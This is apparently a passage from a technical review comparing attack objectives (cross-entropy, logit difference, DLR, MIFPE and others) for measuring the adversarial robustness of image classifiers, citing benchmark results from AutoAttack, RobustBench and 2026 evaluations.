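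Attacking each rival class separately doesn't correct the imbalance by itself. On the adversarial-interpolation network, accuracy was still 66.30% after an attack that lowered the plain score difference from each rival in turn. Attacking each rival with targeted DLR instead reduced accuracy to 37.53%, and doing so with the two-stage attack reduced it to 37.54%.

### Label smoothing

The adversarial-interpolation, feature-scattering and bilateral methods all use label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class a probability below 1 and divide the rest evenly among the other classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens the other classes' logits, so they respond only weakly to changes in the input.

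They tested this by training the same kind of network with and without label smoothing, with a smoothing parameter of 0.5:

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing appeared to add almost six points to the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, but there was no gain under the two-stage attack. The vanishing cross-entropy gradient is unlikely to explain the apparent gain, because smoothing this strong penalizes probabilities near one for any class.

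### Choosing a new scale at every step

An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and correct the scale of the logits. Yu and Xu proposed this in 2023 with a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". Before each gradient calculation, the attacker divides all the logits by the top logit's lead over the second-highest, so that the lead becomes one. The attacker treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The digit recogniser's logits become 3.33, 2.33 and −0.83, and would be the same if the developer had first multiplied the originals by 1,000.

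Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether 1 is the best value for the lead. They looked for the value t that minimizes the rounding error relative to the gradient. They report that the resulting loss, T-MIFPE, outperforms MIFPE, cross-entropy, the logit difference and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Better rounding probably isn't the main reason for any gain over MIFPE. With two classes, the quantity to maximise is t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at 0.278 when t is about 1.28 and is already 0.269 at t = 1. With nine tied rivals, the best t is about 2.1, and t = 1 reaches 70% of the maximum. Using the best t therefore reduces the relative error by less than a third, and that error is normally tiny in single precision. But changing t also changes how much weight cross-entropy gives each rival, which could matter more.

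The same effect could help MIFPE on networks whose gradients never vanish. As the top class's lead shrinks, the attack divides the scores by a smaller number, which widens the gaps between the rival classes' scaled scores. The attack therefore starts by pushing the input towards several rivals and concentrates on the strongest as the input nears the decision boundary.

### The return of the probability difference

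In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven objectives, differences between softmax probabilities were among the worst. Xie and colleagues nevertheless built an attack on one. The attacker raises the strongest rival's probability minus the true class's, p_max − p_y. Its gradient is

p_y ∇CE + p_max ∇ ln p_max

so it has the same two terms as the logit difference, but weights each by a probability.

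In tests on 29 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 100 steps of PGD gave lower robust accuracy with the probability difference as the loss than with cross-entropy, DLR or the logit difference. This held on every network, and the margin over the best of the other three losses ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. The ranking was the same with APGD.

However, PGD gave lower robust accuracy with MIFPE than with this objective on 28 of the 29 networks, for example 71.25% against 71.76% on the first CIFAR-10 network. Xie and colleagues' complete method, the probability margin attack, adds Ma and colleagues' two stages, with 25 steps on one of the two probabilities and 75 on their difference. It beat every other individual attack in the comparison, by at most 0.22 points.

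One explanation for the conflict with the 2017 results is that adversarially trained networks are less confident. The formula supports part of this explanation. When the true class's probability nears one, both ∇CE and p_max vanish, so any network confident enough to make cross-entropy fail also makes the probability difference fail. Cross-entropy clearly still worked on these 29 networks. On the first CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy from 93.27% to 73.98%, and the logit difference reduced it only about two points further. On the network trained by Atzmon and colleagues, the accuracies under these two objectives differed by almost 39 points.

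Two of the 29 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, combine several classifiers. Cross-entropy was much weaker than the logit difference on both, by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on ImageNet. The probability difference also had its smallest advantage for each dataset on these networks, 0.03 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on ImageNet. This fits the confidence explanation, but Xie and colleagues don't report how confident any of the networks were.

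Another possible explanation is that Carlini and Wagner's 2017 method depended on the size of the gradient, whereas Xie and colleagues used only its sign. The probability difference might therefore have failed against a moderately confident network in the first attack but not in the second.

A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by multiplying the logits of one of the 29 networks by 10 and then by 100, and repeating PGD with each objective. This would make the network more confident without changing any label or its training. If the gradient's sign is enough, the probability difference should still work at moderate scales but fail at large ones, along with cross-entropy. The logit difference and MIFPE should give nearly the same results at every scale.

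## How much the choice of objective changes measured robustness

In large comparisons, the choice of objective makes little difference for a typical adversarially trained network if the attacker tunes the search well. For some other defences, it changes measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues expect cross-entropy and the score difference to give success rates within a few percentage points of each other, and Gowal and colleagues found them about equally good on most models.

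### Objective and step rule on 43 networks

Croce and Hein attacked 43 defended networks under L∞ budgets with three objectives: cross-entropy, the difference between the true class's logit and the strongest rival's, and DLR, their rescaled version of that difference. They ran PGD with three fixed step sizes, with and without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They also ran APGD, which starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls and then resumes from the best point so far. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Average robust accuracy was as follows, where the fixed step is the PGD setting that most often did best (momentum, with steps of a quarter of the budget):

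| Objective | PGD, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other objectives lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points.

However, few networks had a gap near the average. Under APGD, three networks account for about three quarters of the 4.5-point average gap between cross-entropy and the logit difference. Cross-entropy barely worked on two of them, the network with a fixed centre for each class and the one trained by Atzmon and colleagues. The third is an MNIST network whose robust accuracy was 24% with cross-entropy and zero with the logit difference. Without these three, the average gap is about 1.2 points. On 33 of the 43 networks, the two objectives gave results within two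 points of each other, and the median gap was less than half a point.

Better tuning doesn't always make the objective less important. On one network trained with the bilateral method, PGD without momentum gave these robust accuracies:

| Step size | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the budget | 61.92% | 59.93% | 61.40% |
| A quarter of the budget | 60.61% | 58.42% | 53.79% |
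| Twice the budget | 54.96% | 52.56% | 38.23% |

The largest steps worked best for all three objectives, and with those steps the results were almost 17 points apart. An evaluator who tried only the smallest steps would conclude that the objective hardly matters.

Croce and Hein also compared the logit difference with DLR on each network, using every PGD version and APGD. The logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR is therefore the safer of the two when the evaluator knows nothing about the defence.

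Under L2 budgets, the objective made almost no difference. On each of the six networks tested, APGD's results with the three objectives differed by at most 0.8 points, and cross-entropy was slightly ahead on four. The six included none of the defences behind the large L∞ gaps, so the small effect may reflect which networks Croce and Hein tested under L2 rather than the norm itself.

### AutoAttack

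AutoAttack avoids relying on a single objective by running four attacks and counting an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks use APGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with targeted DLR, which is aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring incorrect classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine targets, and Square Attack is a random search that doesn't use gradients. On 49 networks, this combination gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

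Used alone, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best component on the same network, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Targeted DLR stayed within 12 points of the best component. On the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested with a budget of 8/255, it came within 0.3 points of the full ensemble.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the objective, because targeted DLR gets nine runs per image and cross-entropy gets one. Croce and Hein also compared targeted DLR with five untargeted restarts of DLR. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, by as much as 12.5 points, while the untargeted version gave lower accuracy on six of nine MNIST networks. The number of runs still differs, but on many CIFAR-10 networks, targeting rival classes separately changed the result more than replacing the logit difference with DLR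 did.

Cross-entropy did best against networks that add randomness to their output. In all nine tests on such networks, APGD used the same search for both objectives and gave lower robust accuracy with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. A wrong label that barely leads may disappear the next time the network processes the image, so one misclassification isn't enough. Croce and Hein point out that raising cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class. Here, lowering the top class's probability suits the attacker's goal better than overtaking it by a little.

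AutoAttack would have some limits whatever objective it used. Tramèr and colleagues note that it only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and that it can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject altered inputs.

### Changing only the objective

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) provides the cleanest large comparison, covering 25 networks from the public collection RobustBench. Every run started from the unaltered image and took 100 steps, each a quarter of the L∞ budget, with no restarts, so only the objective differed.

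Robust accuracy was on average 1.7 points lower with the logit difference than with cross-entropy. On individual networks, it ranged from 1.2 points higher to 6.3 points lower. DLR was weaker than the plain logit difference on all 25 networks, by 0.03 to 1.5 points. DLR's better average in Croce and Hein's tests therefore seems to come from unusual defences, combined with APGD's larger steps.

A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy can change which defence looks best. With cross-entropy as the attack objective, the most robust of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks was one trained with GAIRAT, a method that gives extra weight to images near the decision boundary. It kept 66.67% accuracy, but with the logit difference as the objective it kept 60.40% and ranked fifth.

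Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the same reversal in several methods that give difficult images special treatment. Almost all of them looked more robust than plain adversarial training under PGD and APGD, but less robust under the worst case over AutoAttack's components. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to the methods failing to widen the gap between the true class's score and the next highest score on difficult images, and shrinking it on easy ones, which left many images close to a label change.

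Their remedy trains the network on difficult images with a one-vs-all loss, which has a separate term for each class's logit. In a simplified model where training moves the logits directly, they prove that this loss eventually makes the lead twice as large as weighted cross-entropy does. These networks were more robust to AutoAttack than those trained with the weighting methods.

### Switching objectives during one run

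Each objective can miss a label change that the other finds. *Alternating Objectives* gives an example using a linear classifier with two features and three classes, where the input starts in class 1. Class 2 is the strongest rival, but its boundary is an L2 distance of 0.72 away. Class 3 has a slightly lower score, but its boundary is only 0.50 away. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker who reduces class 1's lead over the strongest rival moves the input towards class 2 and stops with class 1 still ahead by 0.09. Cross-entropy pushes the input towards both rivals at once, and the combined push moves it into class 3's region. (The paper prints a budget of 0.4, which is too small to change the label with the printed weights.) Cross-entropy failed in the example from Robey and colleagues, so an attacker who uses both objectives would succeed in both examples.

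The proposed attack spends the first half of its steps on cross-entropy and the second half on the logit difference or DLR. Compared with the better of its two objectives used alone for all 100 steps, it reduced robust accuracy by these averages:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, then logit difference | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.05 points | 1.39 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 points | 1.19 points |
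| ImageNet | 2.08 points | 2.29 points |

Both combinations beat their single objectives on all 25 networks. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than finishing with it. Switching between the logit difference and DLR barely helped, probably because the two are similar. The paper concludes that no objective is reliable enough on its own, since nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a given network.

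Another test on the CIFAR-10 networks replaced the switch with two separate 50-step runs from the unaltered image, one per objective, and counted a success if either run changed the label. This achieved about 0.8 points of the 1.05-point gain. Most of the gain therefore came from trying two objectives, and the rest from starting the second objective where the first had stopped. The test lacked a control with two runs of the same objective from different starting points, but restarts don't seem to help much here. Giving a three-objective version five random starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every network.

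The paper also questions whether the two-stage attack by Ma and colleagues works by correcting imbalanced gradients. Their attack starts by optimizing a single logit. An attack that never does this, and instead switches among cross-entropy, the logit difference and DLR, beat theirs on 13 of 15 networks, by an average of 0.12 points over all 15. The benefit of their attack could therefore come from switching objectives. This explanation is plausible for the networks tested, but they don't include the four on which Ma and colleagues found their largest gains. On those four, raising only the rival class's logit helped even without a switch.

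### A classifier with one detector per class

Few neural defences resemble the one-vs-all machines that Han and Rubinstein attacked. The closest is asymmetrical adversarial training, a 2020 defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined. It trains a separate detector for each class to give high scores to unaltered images of that class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. One version labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

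The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors without accounting for the true class's score. Like plain descent, which only lowers the true class's score, it can improve its objective without changing the label. This happens if every detector's score rises by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attack can fail this way even with an unlimited budget.

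They replaced the objective with a score difference for one chosen class t:

h_t(x) − max h_i(x)

where h_i is the score from class i's detector and the maximum runs over every class except t. The attacker raises this difference until class t leads by a small margin, and then raises h_t alone to get past the rejection threshold. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD for each wrong class and kept the best result.

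On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of inputs, measured robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. That is lower than the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training, so the defence no longer appeared to be an improvement.

In another version, an ordinary network chooses the label and only that class's detector can reject the image. The developers' attack first changed the network's label and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, even though that detector might belong to a class the network hadn't chosen. A new attack that raised the score of the chosen class's detector reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

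These results support including the top class's score in the objective when the attacker tries to raise a rival's. They don't show how much the score difference contributed by itself, because Tramèr and colleagues also began targeting each class separately. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that further searching would have helped their attack little. That result doesn't show how much the original objective would have lowered accuracy with nine targeted runs.

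### Evaluations in 2026

Recent evaluations pay more attention to how close an attack comes to the best known result. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, does this with methods that search for the smallest change that alters the label. For each image, it takes the smallest change that any attack in its pool has found. The share of images that survive at each budget then forms a curve called the attack frontier. An attack's score is

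(A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_frontier)

where A_attack and A_frontier are the areas under the attack's own curve and the frontier, up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. If A₀ is 1.8, the frontier's area is 0.8 and the attack's is 0.84, the score is 0.96. The score depends on the pool, because an image that every attack in the pool handles badly makes all of them look better than they are. It also rates complete attacks, so a high score may come from the search method as much as the objective.

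Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this score to build ensembles. Their procedure starts with nothing and repeatedly adds whichever run, or extension of a run, raises the score most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The pool includes a version of APGD that looks for the smallest change, with either cross-entropy or DLR. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The largest ensembles divide their 12,000 queries per image as follows:

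| Norm | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| L2 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 9,100 |
| L∞ | 3,200 | 4,300 | 4,500 |

Cross-entropy and DLR also both appear in the smallest ensembles, which have 4,000 queries. The procedure added the second objective instead of using those queries for more restarts of an attack it had already chosen. This suggests that the two objectives do best on different images, much as the 2022 comparison found.

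Under L∞, the procedure used thousands of queries on random restarts and only 100 on runs aimed at a particular rival class. AutoAttack, by contrast, relies on targeted DLR. But AutoAttack is designed to find any perturbation that changes the label within one perturbation budget, whereas the new ensembles are designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes it, across all budgets.

At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the two evaluations gave similar results. On the 13 test networks, the largest ensemble's robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's under L∞, 0.6 points lower under L1 and 1.5 points lower under L2. The widest gap was 4.8 points, on an ImageNet network trained against L∞ attacks but tested with an L2 attack. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks, which were among the networks used to build the ensemble, the L2 results differed by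 at most 0.1 points.

Both evaluations already combine cross-entropy with DLR, so their agreement doesn't mean that the objective has stopped mattering. The ensembles also differ from AutoAttack in their search methods, restarts and number of queries, so the remaining gaps can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Scionis and colleagues note that their pool contains only gradient attacks and can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide or distort the gradient. Such defences produced many of the largest differences between objectives in 2020.

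The number of steps can matter far more than any of these gaps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. They measured the score difference between the true class and a fixed rival, the one that was strongest on the unaltered image. They compared 10-step and 200-step PGD under the same L2 budget, with five restarts per step size. With the longer attack, the share of correctly classified images that survived fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

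The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would later lose the most, with a rank correlation of −0.006. Huang and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call drift. Drift is the extra fall in the score difference from taking repeated steps instead of a single full-sized step, divided by the largest fall that the gradient at the original image predicts. If the gradient predicts a fall of 2.0, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.5, the drift is 0.5. An encoder's median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss.

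Huang and colleagues then repeated the analysis, choosing the strongest rival again at each altered image, and the correlation was 0.797. Keeping one rival therefore hardly affected which encoders looked fragile. The correlation depends only on the order of the encoders, so it doesn't show how much a different objective would have changed their survival rates.
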